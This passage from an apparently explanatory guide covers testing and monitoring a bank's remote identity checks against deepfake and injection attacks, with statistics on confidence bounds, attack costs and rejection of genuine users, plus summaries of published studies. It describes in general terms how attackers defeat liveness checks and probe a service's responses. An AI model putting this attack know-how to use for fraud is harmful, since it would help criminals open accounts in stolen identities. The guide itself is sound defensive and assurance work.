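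The same price is trivial to a fraudster targeting Larkfield. Someone who expects to make €2,000 from a fraudulent account won't be put off by two cents, even if they have to solve 50 puzzles to open one. The bank can use a CAPTCHA to reduce the number of automated applications its staff have to review, and should judge it by how well it does that. It should not count the CAPTCHA as one of the controls that keep a fraudster with a forged identity card from opening an account.

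## From test counts to an estimate of risk

Larkfield's main claim is that an attacker succeeds in no more than 2 per cent of campaigns, where a campaign is everything one attacker does to open an account in one person's name. The bank will get counts of attempts and successes from a test report. The usual next step is to calculate an estimate with confidence bounds and base the pass-or-fail decision on them, as NIST (2020) describes for performance tests of instruments. The calculation is short, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to count and allowing for an attacker who doesn't choose attacks at random.

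### When no attack succeeds

Suppose that testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have exactly a 5 per cent chance:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, this gives 0.99 per cent. A quick approximation is 3/n, the "rule of 3", which NIST (2015) considers satisfactory for 30 or more trials. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) also use the rule, but at 80 per cent confidence, which replaces the 3 with 1.61 and lowers the bound for 300 error-free trials to 0.54 per cent. A buyer comparing two suppliers therefore needs both bounds at the same confidence level.

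It is tempting to think that 100 clean tests rule out a rate of 1 in 100. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* works out that they give only about 63 per cent confidence, and that 95 per cent confidence takes 299 tests. Larkfield's limit is 2 per cent, so it needs fewer:

| Successes in the test | Campaigns needed to put the upper bound at or below 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
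| 2 | 313 |

These numbers use a one-sided bound, because the bank worries only about a rate that is too high. The first number would be 183 if we used the upper end of a two-sided 95 per cent interval.

The bank should not plan for exactly 149 campaigns, because a system with a true rate of 1 per cent, half the limit, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through them without a successful attack. The plan should allow for a few successful attacks and fix the number of campaigns beforehand. If testers add campaigns after each successful attack until the figure looks acceptable, the stated confidence level no longer holds for the bound. NIST gives a related warning about the "rule of 30", a rule of thumb that a test should produce at least 30 errors. Testers who continue until they have 30 errors can't know in advance how large the test will be.

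### What counts as one trial

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. But suppose the 300 attempts came from two testers who made ten masks and showed each one 30 times. If a mask that fails once nearly always fails again, the bank learns little more from all 30 attempts with that mask than from the first.

| Counted by | Number | Upper bound after no successes | What the bound describes |
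|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 300 | 1.0% | How often these ten masks get through for these two testers |
| Fake | 10 | 26% | What share of masks made this way would get through |
| Attacker | 2 | 78% | What share of equally skilled people would find a way in |

A criminal will bring a different mask, so the first row is the least useful, though it is the one a supplier would most like to quote. The other two rows assume that repeated attempts add nothing, which is too harsh. A standard correction from survey statistics covers the cases in between. With m attempts per fake and a correlation of ρ between attempts with the same fake,

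effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.1, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 77 independent attempts, and the bound is 3.8 per cent. Sixty masks shown five times each would be equivalent to about 214 independent attempts, and the bound would be 1.4 per cent. If no attempt succeeds, the test gives no information about ρ, so the tester has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value.

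For matching errors, the FIDO Alliance handles this problem by bootstrapping. The laboratory draws people at random from its test group, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's attempts and recalculates the error rate. It repeats this at least 1,000 times and calculates the bound from the spread of results. When there are no errors, resampling can only produce more zeros, so the laboratory uses the rule of 3 instead. At the lowest level, it may count 300 comparisons from 25 people, each of whom appears in 24 of them.

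For fake faces, the pass rule uses the raw rate without a confidence interval. The laboratory attacks 15 people's enrolments ten times each with every type of fake, and a type passes if no more than 10 of the 150 attempts succeed. Ten of 150 is 6.7 per cent, under the 7 per cent limit, but the 95 per cent upper bound is about 11 per cent even if the attempts are independent. The ten successes could also come from one mask that works every time or from ten masks that each work once in ten attempts, and trying again with the same mask helps the attacker only in the second case.

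### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The FIDO Alliance uses this formula to calculate how the risk grows when a device accepts any of several enrolled fingers. At p = 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. FIDO requires face verification services to stop a user after five transactions. If a service accepted one type of fake 7 per cent of the time, the most FIDO allows, five transactions would give an attacker a 30 per cent chance of at least one success. FIDO advises laboratories to switch the attempt limit off during testing, so the rate on a certificate is for a single transaction. One transaction may include several photos.

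The formula overstates the risk when the same fake keeps failing for the same reason, and understates it when the attacker learns. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point with each attempt. Ten attempts then give a 43 per cent chance of getting in, compared with 10 per cent if the attacker learns nothing. A test report should therefore list successes in the order they happened. Three successes in the last 20 of 150 campaigns suggest that the testers had found an attack that worked, which an average over all 150 would hide.

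An attempt limit caps k for each identity, but an attacker can use several identities. With 50 stolen identities, three attempts each and a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt, the attacker has a 78 per cent chance of getting in at least once. To hold that chance to 5 per cent, Larkfield would need a success rate of about 1 in 2,900 per attempt, and demonstrating that rate would take almost 9,000 attempts without a success. The limit still raises the price of each attempt, by about €7 if a stolen identity costs €20 and allows three attempts, and by less if identities are cheaper.

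### The worst attack type

The ISO/IEC standard requires a separate APCER for each type of fake because an average can hide the one that works. Larkfield's limit also needs to apply to each type of attack separately. If nine types never work and the tenth type works 20 per cent of the time, the average is 2 per cent, which would meet the limit. But an attacker who uses only the tenth type gets in one time in five.

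For face verification, the FIDO Alliance limits accepted fakes to 7 per cent for any one type and 4 per cent across all 14 types, at both certification levels. (The looser 15 per cent limit applies to its programme for biometric components in login devices.) An overall rate can hide differences between types. The product with a certified rate of 1.76 per cent would have accepted 37 fakes in a full test of 2,100 attempts. Those could be spread evenly across the types, or three types could account for ten each and a fourth for the other seven.

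The highest of many noisy rates tends to be too high, so reporting the worst type tends to overstate the risk, though this is a much smaller mistake than reporting the average. If all 14 types had a true rate of 4 per cent, the worst would still typically show about 10 successes in 150, or 7 per cent. The tester should repeat the worst attack with new fakes and use the second result.

Averaging over victims is misleading in the same way. According to Mobile ID World, the median system in the Department of Homeland Security's matching test falsely matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as randomly chosen people. A matcher with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs might therefore falsely match about 1 in 900 when a thief picks a look-alike's card. Only one system in the test stayed below 1 in 10,000 for demographically similar pairs.

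### Why stage error rates can't simply be multiplied

A supplier may reason that if forged cards pass the document check 10 per cent of the time and fake videos pass the liveness check 7 per cent of the time, an attack on both succeeds only 0.7 per cent of the time. The correct formula is

P(passes both) = P(passes the document check) × P(passes liveness, given that it passed the document check).

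The second factor is 7 per cent only if the two checks fail independently. Someone with the skill and equipment to make a convincing fake card may well make a convincing fake video too. If every fake video that passes comes with a card that passes, the combined rate is 7 per cent, ten times the supplier's figure.

The actual rate could be higher than 7 per cent, because both rates describe attacks built for one stage. An attacker who designs for the whole chain may do better, as Cao and colleagues did.

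When a device combines two biometrics, such as a face and a fingerprint, the FIDO Alliance has laboratories calculate the acceptance rate from the combined final decision. Larkfield should do the same and count each campaign as one trial with one outcome. The results for each stage are also worth keeping because they show which check stopped the attack.

### What a success costs the attacker

An attacker who spends c on each campaign and succeeds with probability p needs 1/p campaigns on average, so

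cost per success = c / p.

Before preparation costs, the attack pays if this is less than V, the value of an account to the attacker. With the invented figures from the earlier profit calculation, c = €20 and V = €2,000, the results are:

| Success rate per campaign | Cost per success | Average profit per account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €4,000 | −€2,000 |
| 1% | €2,000 | €0 |
| 2% | €1,000 | €1,000 |

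Larkfield could therefore meet its 2 per cent claim and still be worth attacking. An attacker who spends €5,000 on preparation would need five successful accounts, or about 250 campaigns, to recover the money. This would deter many people working alone, but a seller who spreads the cost of a tool over 20 buyers needs only €250 from each.

The bank can change this calculation without improving its face check. If it restricts transfers from new accounts so that each account is worth at most €1,000 to a criminal, a 2 per cent success rate no longer pays. Doubling the cost of a campaign, for instance by making phones harder to reuse, could have the same effect. Both calculations rely on guesses about the attacker's costs. Testers can help by recording what they spent, including their working time.

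### Rare attacks and many genuine customers

So far the calculations have concerned only attackers, but most applicants are genuine. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 sessions is an attack and that the check detects 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of genuine users. In 100,000 sessions:

| | Attacks | Genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 95 | 1,998 |
| Accepted | 5 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 rejections, or 4.5 per cent, are attacks, so the bank would be wrong to treat a rejection as proof of fraud. If staff spend ten minutes on each rejected case, confirming the 95 attacks will take about 350 hours. If there were ten times as many attacks, about a third of the rejections would be attacks, even though the check would be no better.

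The same arithmetic helps in choosing a product. Biometric Update gives both error rates for three liveness checks in the Department of Homeland Security's test. If those rates held at Larkfield, 100,000 sessions with 100 attacks would produce:

| Liveness check | Fakes accepted in the test | Genuine users rejected in the test | Attacks missed | Customers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% | about 2 | under 500 |
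| Idemia, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | about 3 | about 4,800 |
| An unnamed active check | 0% | 6% | 0 | about 6,000 |

The third product stops about two more attacks than the first and turns away at least 5,500 more customers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the loss from each attack. The true attack success rate may also be above zero even if no attacks succeeded in the laboratory, so the third product may stop fewer than two additional attacks.

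Attackers go where attacks work, so a weakness in the check can raise the base rate of attacks as well as the share missed. Medical screening, where this calculation is familiar, doesn't have this problem, because a disease does not become more common when the test is bad at finding it. Since the bank doesn't know its true base rate, it should repeat the calculation for a range of values, perhaps from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

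### Unequal rejection of genuine users

An average false rejection rate can hide a group of customers who fail much more often. The US General Services Administration tested five commercial identity checks on 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph their identity cards and faces. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, report the results under code names:

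| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin for group differences | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
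| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

To find the margin, Fatima and colleagues resampled the participants 1,000 times and recorded the largest shift in any group's rate each time. Using the largest shift reduces the risk of a false alarm from checking many groups at once, but it also makes the margin wide. Marmot would still count as equitable if one group failed 7 per cent of the time and another 14 per cent. Hedgehog gets the same label although it rejected more than half of all genuine users. "Equitable" here means that the study didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that the groups fare alike.

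The figures probably understate the problem, because they exclude people who gave up before trying all five products. They also don't measure how well the products stopped fraud, so a strict product and an unreliable one would look the same. GSA planned further analysis of which step caused the most false rejections. The researchers finished recruiting in April 2024, and the products have probably changed since.

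The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test in which a product must reject fewer than 6 per cent of genuine attempts in each age, gender and skin-tone group. Even Marmot's overall rate was well above that. The conditions differ, though, because FIDO's volunteers are motivated, may practise first and follow laboratory procedures. In *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield trace their work on uncertainty to a 1994 question about why field results differ from laboratory results, "often by orders of magnitude". A confidence interval accounts for sampling variation within one test, but not for the change in conditions between the laboratory and customers' homes.

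Larkfield's claim allows the system to reject at most 5 per cent of genuine applicants, about half the rate of the best product in the government study. Meeting this limit may require retries and staff review. The limit should also apply to each group separately, which takes many volunteers. Even if 50 people from one group each apply once and all get through, the true rejection rate for that group could still be almost 6 per cent. If the bank offers rejected customers another way to prove their identity, the testers have to include it because attackers can use it too.

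### Larkfield's claim, restated

Suppose four testers run 240 campaigns against Larkfield and open one account. The upper bound on the success rate is just under 2 per cent, so the claim appears to pass. But the success came from a forged card combined with a face swap injected on an iPhone, a method the testers used in only 20 campaigns. The observed success rate for that method is 5 per cent, with an upper bound of 22 per cent.

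The bank therefore hires four new testers, who each run 80 campaigns with that method and new identities. They open two accounts in 320 campaigns. In a separate trial, the system turns away 35 of 1,000 genuine applicants. The security team rewrites its claim:

> Testers using the most successful method we found opened a usable account in 2 of 320 campaigns (0.6 per cent) against version 6.2 of the app. If campaigns are independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on this rate is 1.95 per cent. At the same settings, the system turned away 3.5 per cent of genuine applicants, with an upper bound of 4.6 per cent.

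The result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Campaigns by the same tester are independent | The bound is so close to 2% that even a slight correlation would push it over the limit |
| Attackers resemble the four testers as a group | One tester opened both accounts, in 80 campaigns; that tester's rate is 2.5%, with an upper bound of 7.7% |
| No better method exists within the budget | The attacker's success rate could be much higher |
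| Staff treat test applications like any others | Staff who expect a test may catch more fakes than usual |
| A campaign costs €20 and an account is worth no more than €1,000 to the attacker | Attacks may pay even at a success rate below 2% |

The first two assumptions are doubtful enough that the team should call this a narrow pass and pay for more testers before paying for more campaigns.

The second claim is that in at least 95 per cent of trials, an attacker with 50 identities will have no more than one usable account open at any time. This claim is less well supported than the first. If each campaign succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the bank never linked the applications, it would be true in only 74 per cent of trials. For the claim to hold, the success rate per campaign would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent, or the bank would have to recognise the attacker behind different names.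 Testing the claim directly would take at least 59 trials without a failure. Each trial uses 50 identities and takes 20 working days, so the total would be 2,950 applications and 1,180 working days. Larkfield can't run that many trials, so it lists the second claim as unproven and limits what new accounts can send.

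## Testing and monitoring the live service

Larkfield's narrow pass covers version 6.2 of its app. Suppose the bank's server also accepts applications from version 5.8, which some people still use, and anyone without a suitable phone can apply in a web browser. An attacker can choose any of these routes, so the bank has to test the installed service as well as the product. It also has to keep monitoring the service after the tests end, because its software and the attackers' methods will change.

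### What a product test leaves out

A supplier can't test choices that the bank makes later, and some of these choices can undo a good laboratory result:

| Part of the installed service | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Older app versions | Does the server still accept them, and which defences do they lack? |
| Browser capture | Which signs of injection can the service still collect? A web page can usually check less about the device than an app can |
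| Fallback routes | What can someone do after failing, such as join a video call or send documents by email? |
| Thresholds | Do the bank's settings match those in the laboratory report? |
| Human reviewers | What do they see, and can they overrule the software? |
| Account recovery | Can someone with only a convincing selfie change the phone number or the stored portrait? |

*Living a Lie* (2024) examined 18 face-recognition libraries, the ready-made components that developers build into their apps, and found security faults in more than half of them, mostly related to the liveness check. The faults affected about 40 per cent of the 802 apps it found using such libraries. An attacker could exploit these faults in the software around the face check without making a deepfake, so a laboratory test that measured only how well a model recognises fakes would have missed them.

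Capture conditions also affect test results. The press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) reports that in the Department of Homeland Security's second test series, passive liveness checks processed samples that the testers had already collected, while active checks had to handle the full capture process with real users. A passive product's result there is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform inside Larkfield's app.

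A stricter threshold won't necessarily make up for a poor check. Biometric Update reports that one document checker in the same series rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10 per cent of fraudulent ones.

Account recovery deserves its own test. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) identifies account recovery and remote account opening as the main financial exposures where a liveness check is the only barrier. Larkfield limits what new accounts can send, but an attacker who takes over an old account gets its savings and higher limits. If the attacker can also replace the stored portrait, they will pass every later face match with their own face.

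The bank should report the attack success rate for each route separately. Suppose that attacks succeed 0.5 per cent of the time in the current app, 3 per cent in the browser, and 10 per cent on the video call offered to people who failed elsewhere. If 95 per cent of applicants use the app, 4 per cent the browser and 1 per cent the video call, the average weighted by traffic is 0.7 per cent. But an attacker who deliberately fails the other checks to get a video call will succeed 10 per cent of the time.

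### Two early studies of commercial services

In *rtCaptcha*, Uzun, Chung and colleagues (2018) sent fake faces of ten people to four cloud face-matching services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. The six kinds of fake included computer-generated heads, sketches, and photos with a cartoon character's eyes and mouth pasted in. The services accepted 222 of the 240 fakes (92.5 per cent) as the enrolled person. A face matcher that recognises a sketch of the right person isn't obviously malfunctioning, so the result mainly shows how much a service depends on its liveness check.

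Uzun and colleagues proposed a check in which the user reads a CAPTCHA aloud on camera. Their 31 volunteers took 0.93 seconds on average to respond and were right 89.2 per cent of the time, whereas automated solvers of the period took about six seconds and were right about a third of the time. The protection depended on this gap in speed, so a bank would have to measure it again with today's solvers. The design also did not cover attackers who answer in person while software puts the victim's face over their own, as police say the Murcia suspect did.

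In *Seeing is Living?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader test. They built LiveBugger, a framework for testing liveness services with deepfakes, and used it on six large Chinese suppliers, identified only by code names. Their attacker had one photo of the victim and no inside knowledge. An attack counted only if the fake passed the liveness check, the face match and any deepfake detector.

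| What the service asks for | Success of the best attacks |
|---|---|
| A photo | Over 95% on two of the five services tested |
| A video without instructions | Over 40% on all five services tested, and over 90% on one |
| A video of the user speaking given digits | Over 60% on one service |
| A video of requested movements | Up to 80% on one service |

Random digits and movements added little protection. One supplier said it checked whether the user's lips matched the digits, but its service accepted videos in which the lips didn't move. A buyer who relied on the supplier's documentation would have wrongly believed the service had this defence.

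One service accepted 78 per cent of fake photos but only 68 per cent of genuine ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Li and colleagues built the fakes from photos the service had already accepted, while the genuine photos were a random sample. Even so, rejecting about a third of genuine photos is a problem in itself.

They also tested suppliers elsewhere, including a German one whose product had passed ISO/IEC 30107-3 tests for presentation attacks. Deepfakes submitted directly to its service succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. This is to be expected, since the ISO tests cover only fakes shown to a camera.

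Finally, the researchers attacked four apps in public use, from an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. Volunteers registered accounts and let the researchers try to break into them. The attacks worked on all four apps. The paper gives only a pass or fail for each app, so it shows that the weakness reached live services but not how often the attacks succeed. Both the deepfakes and the services have changed since 2022, so none of these percentages describes a product on sale today.

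### What tests in 2025 and 2026 measured

Recent figures come from several kinds of test, few of which cover a complete service. The Department of Homeland Security's latest liveness test compared products at a test facility. By Biometric Update's count, three of six active products and one of 12 passive products kept accepted attacks within the minimum limit. *X-rated Compliance Theater* attacked ten commercial age-estimation providers, which is closer to what Larkfield needs, but an age check doesn't examine a document or match a particular person.

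In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) tested live sessions on a system they had built. Six volunteers took part in 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which software replaced their faces in real time. They held still, then followed random instructions from the system, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. A public deepfake detector scored the video. When the volunteers held still, it rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session 87.8 per cent of the time. Averaging its scores over the movements raised this to 98.8 per cent.

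Some movements were much less useful than others. With one of the two face-swap programs, covering part of the face lowered the figure from 91 to 84 per cent. Firc and colleagues had turned on a feature that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, but they didn't repeat the test with it off. The drop could also be partly due to chance, since this was one of eight comparisons. A supplier that asks users to cover their mouths because this exposed older deepfakes should check whether it still exposes current ones.

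The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. These figures exclude sessions that timed out, which Firc and colleagues discarded without keeping a count. A live service has to count them, since a customer who runs out of time doesn't get an account. The attackers used the programs unmodified and did not adapt their attacks to the detector.

### A test that a vendor announced

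Citadelo's *Putting Innovatrics to the Test* (2026) describes a 16-day attempt to defeat Innovatrics' identity-check software. Innovatrics chose Citadelo, a security firm, after a customer engagement required independent proof that the software could resist injection attacks. The testers worked from public documentation, released apps and public interfaces. They got past the Android app's protections and took control of its memory, then tried to substitute false images at three points. All three attempts failed, which Citadelo attributes largely to checks on the server.

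This is useful evidence. The testers could choose their own approach and change it, and they found that defeating the app was not enough to defeat the service. However, the published account omits most of what a buyer would need to judge the result:

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | No successes in 20 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 14%; in 300 it gives 1% |
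| Number of testers | Sixteen days could mean 16 person-days or several times that |
| Software version and thresholds | A buyer can't tell whether the result applies to its own installation |
| Quality of the fakes | If the software noticed only the substitution, the test does not show that it can recognise a good deepfake |
| Genuine users rejected | A very strict setting could have produced the same result |
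| Detailed results beyond Android | The testers looked at the iPhone version only briefly, and the account mentions no browser test |

Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* reports that one team without inside knowledge tried for 16 days to inject images into Innovatrics' software, mainly through the Android app, and failed. Another laboratory renewed the software's Level 2 certificate for detecting fakes shown to the camera. Neither test combined the two kinds of attack, and the results support a narrower claim than the article's conclusion that the software offers "elite protection".

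Other suppliers have announced longer tests. iProov (2026) describes a 40-day evaluation of its product by Ingenium. Ingenium Biometrics Laboratories' *FaceTec Ingenium Level 5 Pass Letter* reports a 30-day test of FaceTec's product. The "5" in the title comes from a scale that FaceTec extended. The laboratory tested the product at its own Level 2, which it considers equivalent to the highest level in CEN's specification. A longer test gives testers more time to adapt, but none of these tests covers Larkfield's fallback routes or staff.

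### Running the test

Larkfield starts with written authorisation. The bank, its supplier and any cloud company whose systems the test involves should sign it. It lists the dates, routes and permitted methods, and names the testers and anyone who can stop the work. Li and colleagues paid for the services they tested, stayed within the recommended request rates, and attacked live apps only through accounts whose owners had agreed. Their discussion of ethics doesn't mention permission from the companies that ran the apps. A bank that commissions its own test has no reason to leave that permission unclear.

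The testers then need identities. They can impersonate volunteers who consent, and the bank can invent people for tests of synthetic identities. The testers should not use real customers' photos. Making a forged identity card may be illegal even for a test, so the bank needs legal advice and perhaps specimens from the issuing authority. Two people outside the review team should hold a sealed list of the test applications. They can then close the resulting accounts and prevent false reports to the police and credit agencies, while reviewers treat the applications like any others.

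The scope covers every route in the first table, including combinations such as failing verification in the app and then recovering an account by phone. Testers who reach a customer database should record that they got in, copy nothing and stop. The bank sets a date for deleting the volunteers' images.

Testers should start by exploring and changing their attacks, then count how often the best one works with new identities, as in Larkfield's second round of campaigns.

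Testers should tell the bank and the supplier about a serious weakness privately, without waiting for the final report, and all three should agree on when the supplier will warn its other customers. When Li and colleagues reported their findings, the suppliers acknowledged them and one announced a project on deepfake detection, but an acknowledgement doesn't show that anyone has repaired the service.

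Testers first repeat the attack that worked. If it used to succeed 20 per cent of the time, the chance of 14 independent failures in a row would be only about 4 per cent (0.8¹⁴) unless the repair had helped. Showing that the rate is now below 2 per cent would take 149 failures in a row. Testers should also vary the attack, because a supplier can block one video without fixing the weakness behind it. They should keep some of their fakes back from the supplier, which might otherwise train its detector on them. The bank then checks that the repair hasn't raised the rejection rate for genuine applicants.

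### What attackers learn from the service's answers

Before attacking, Li and colleagues probed each service to find out what it checked. In one probe, they submitted ordinary videos and the same videos with the frames in random order. If both passed equally often, the service wasn't checking whether the movement was continuous. Given enough attempts, an attacker can learn this even if the service returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

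Attackers can work faster when a service returns more detailed answers. One supplier's demonstration app returned a score for its confidence that a video was an attack. Li and colleagues never completely bypassed it, but they could see a new approach lower the score from 0.99 to about 0.5, the detection threshold. They also used answers from one check to attack another. Altering the victim's photo beforehand so that it would pass a supplier's photo check raised their success rate against the video check from 22 to 86 per cent on one service and from 5 to 13 per cent on another.

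Giving a reason for rejection can save an attacker a great deal of effort. Suppose a fake application needs a document, a face and a video, and the attacker has ten versions of each, only one of which works. The attacker needs at most 28 attempts if the service checks the parts in order and reports the first one that failed, but may need 1,000 if it reports only that the application was rejected.

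Genuine applicants need some help, or many will give up. Larkfield can tell them before the decision that their picture is too dark or too far away, but not say afterwards which security check failed. It should test this compromise by giving two groups of testers the same budget and showing only one group the detailed messages. The testers should also time the responses, since an unusually fast rejection may reveal which stage produced it.

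### Monitoring after the test

Signs of an attack can appear in session data outside the image. Haider lists an emulated phone, a virtual camera, and a device or location that doesn't fit the identity document. He notes that FinCEN counts a third-party webcam plugin as a warning sign but doesn't treat any single sign as proof. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends comparing such signals across channels. Larkfield needs to do this for its second claim, because an attacker with 50 identities may stand out only when the applications are compared.

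Response time is a weaker signal. In the sessions that Firc and colleagues recorded, genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to complete a movement, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two face-swap programs. A randomly chosen attack session had a slower average response than a randomly chosen genuine one 73 per cent of the time. *When AI Meets Wall Street* recommends strict time limits, but because the times overlap so much, a strict limit would turn away many genuine users, and an attacker with a faster computer might still meet it. Treating slow responses as one reason for a closer look would be safer.

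For the closer look, Haider suggests giving reviewers a short script: check for device warnings, see whether the applicant's details fit together, and decide whether to ask for a second step, such as a call to a number verified elsewhere. Reviewers shouldn't be asked to judge whether a face seems real. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, considers human review of deepfakes no longer reliable. Staff did catch the Murcia suspect, but only after a visible fault in his software.

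Counts of blocked attacks include only the attempts that somebody noticed. The security company Group-IB recorded 8,065 injection attempts at one financial institution between January and August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. That is about 33 a day, so the threat there was real, but other attempts may have gone unnoticed. In 2023, FaceTec advertised more than a billion liveness checks a year "with no reports of fraud". This could mean there was very little fraud, or that nobody traced it back to the liveness check.

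Write p for the true share of attacks that succeed, q for the share of successes that someone later discovers, and r for the share of failures that the service recognises as attacks. The success rate in the bank's records is then

recorded rate = pq / (pq + (1 − p)r).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and that the bank recognises all 900 failures as attacks but later discovers only 20 of the successes. It would then record 20 successes in 920 known attacks, or 2.2 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. If a better deepfake doubles the true rate to 20 per cent but the bank still discovers only 20 successes, the recorded rate rises only to 2.4 per cent.

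To find some of the missing successes, the bank can re-examine a random sample of the applications it accepted. The second examination has to use different evidence, such as a letter to the person's registered address, because running the same software again would repeat its mistakes. It can sample suspicious cases more heavily, provided that it corrects for this afterwards:

| Accepted accounts | Number | Re-examined | Fraudulent | Estimated total |
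|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning sign | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Without one | 48,000 | 500 | 1 | 96 |

The estimate is 136 fraudulent accounts. Without the correction, the 11 frauds found in 1,000 examined accounts would give an estimate of 550. Most of the corrected estimate comes from a single account, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for that row runs from about 2 to 530. If the second examination misses half of the frauds, the true total is probably twice the 136 estimated.

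When the bank confirms a fraud, it should trace the case back to the check that passed it. It can do this only if it has kept the route, software versions, thresholds, scores, device signals and reviewer's decision for each application. If nine of 12 fraudulent accounts came through the browser, which handles 4 per cent of applications, the bank should investigate that route first. It can then search for other accepted accounts with the same traces. Haider advises asking suppliers how long they keep session evidence, which matters because a fraud may take months to surface. For the same reason, the bank should compare accounts of the same age, or the newest ones will look safest.

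Monitoring can also supply material for new tests. The designers of advCAPTCHA learned from attackers' wrong answers, and Larkfield's testers can similarly begin the next round with methods that real attackers have tried.

### When a claim lapses

Larkfield's claim ends when the app or the supplier's models change, or after six months. In practice, the bank needs to know what to repeat after each kind of change:

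| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates a model | The strongest known attacks, some new ones, and the trial with genuine users |
| The app or browser client changes | Injection tests on that platform |
| The bank changes a threshold, attempt limit or fallback route | Tests of the complete affected route, with both error rates |
| A new class of attack appears, or an old one becomes much cheaper | The threat model first, then tests with that attack |
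| Confirmed frauds suggest a rate above the limit | The investigation and the full test; the bank suspends the claim in the meantime |
| Six months pass | The full test, preferably with new testers |

A cloud supplier can change a model without telling the bank. The contract should require notice, and the bank can also submit the same set of test images every day. If the scores shift, something has changed. Unchanged scores suggest that the model is the same but don't prove it, because an update may affect only other kinds of image.

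The bank may learn of new attacks from fraud cases, researchers or public catalogues. InsiderPH's *New EU benchmark targets AI threats to KYC systems* (2025) reports that MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had published a scenario from iProov's testers in which an injected face swap gets past mobile identity checks. iProov sells a defence against such attacks, so the bank should try the scenario on its own service before deciding how much the attack matters.

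These rules shouldn't delay urgent repairs. If the supplier fixes a weakness that criminals are using, Larkfield should install the fix at once, treat the old claim as lapsed, and run the retest while the new version is in use.

### What an assurance report must contain

An assurance report gives the bank's managers, auditors or customers the evidence for a robustness claim. It should contain:

| Item | Details |
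|---|---|
| Claim | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget; the highest acceptable success rate; the date when the bank fixed them |
| Service | Versions, thresholds, platforms and routes, including any that the testers left out |
| Testers | Who paid them, what they knew, how many person-days they had, and whether they could adapt |
| Attacks | Each type and point of entry, and whether the fakes matched the intended victim |
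| Counts | Attempts, campaigns, fakes, victims and testers; successes in order and by attack type; timeouts |
| Uncertainty | The upper bound, its confidence level and the assumptions behind it |
| Genuine users | Rejections at the same settings, by device and by group |
| Repairs | What the testers found, what the supplier changed, and the results of the retest |
| Monitoring | The signals in use, the sampling of accepted cases, and frauds traced to each check |
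| Expiry | The changes that end the claim, and a final date |

The commonest ways such reports mislead are:

- They give "all attacks blocked" as the result without saying how many attacks there were.
- They average over attack types or routes.
- They present a laboratory test of a product as a test of the installed service.
- They quote a "level" without naming the scale or the laboratory.
- They put a certificate for fakes shown to a camera beside an injection test, as if someone had tested the two together.
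- They take the attack success rate from a strict setting and the rejection rate for genuine users from a lenient one.
- They leave out timeouts and abandoned applications.
- They count a supplier's promise of a repair as a successful retest.
- They treat an absence of reported fraud as an absence of fraud.
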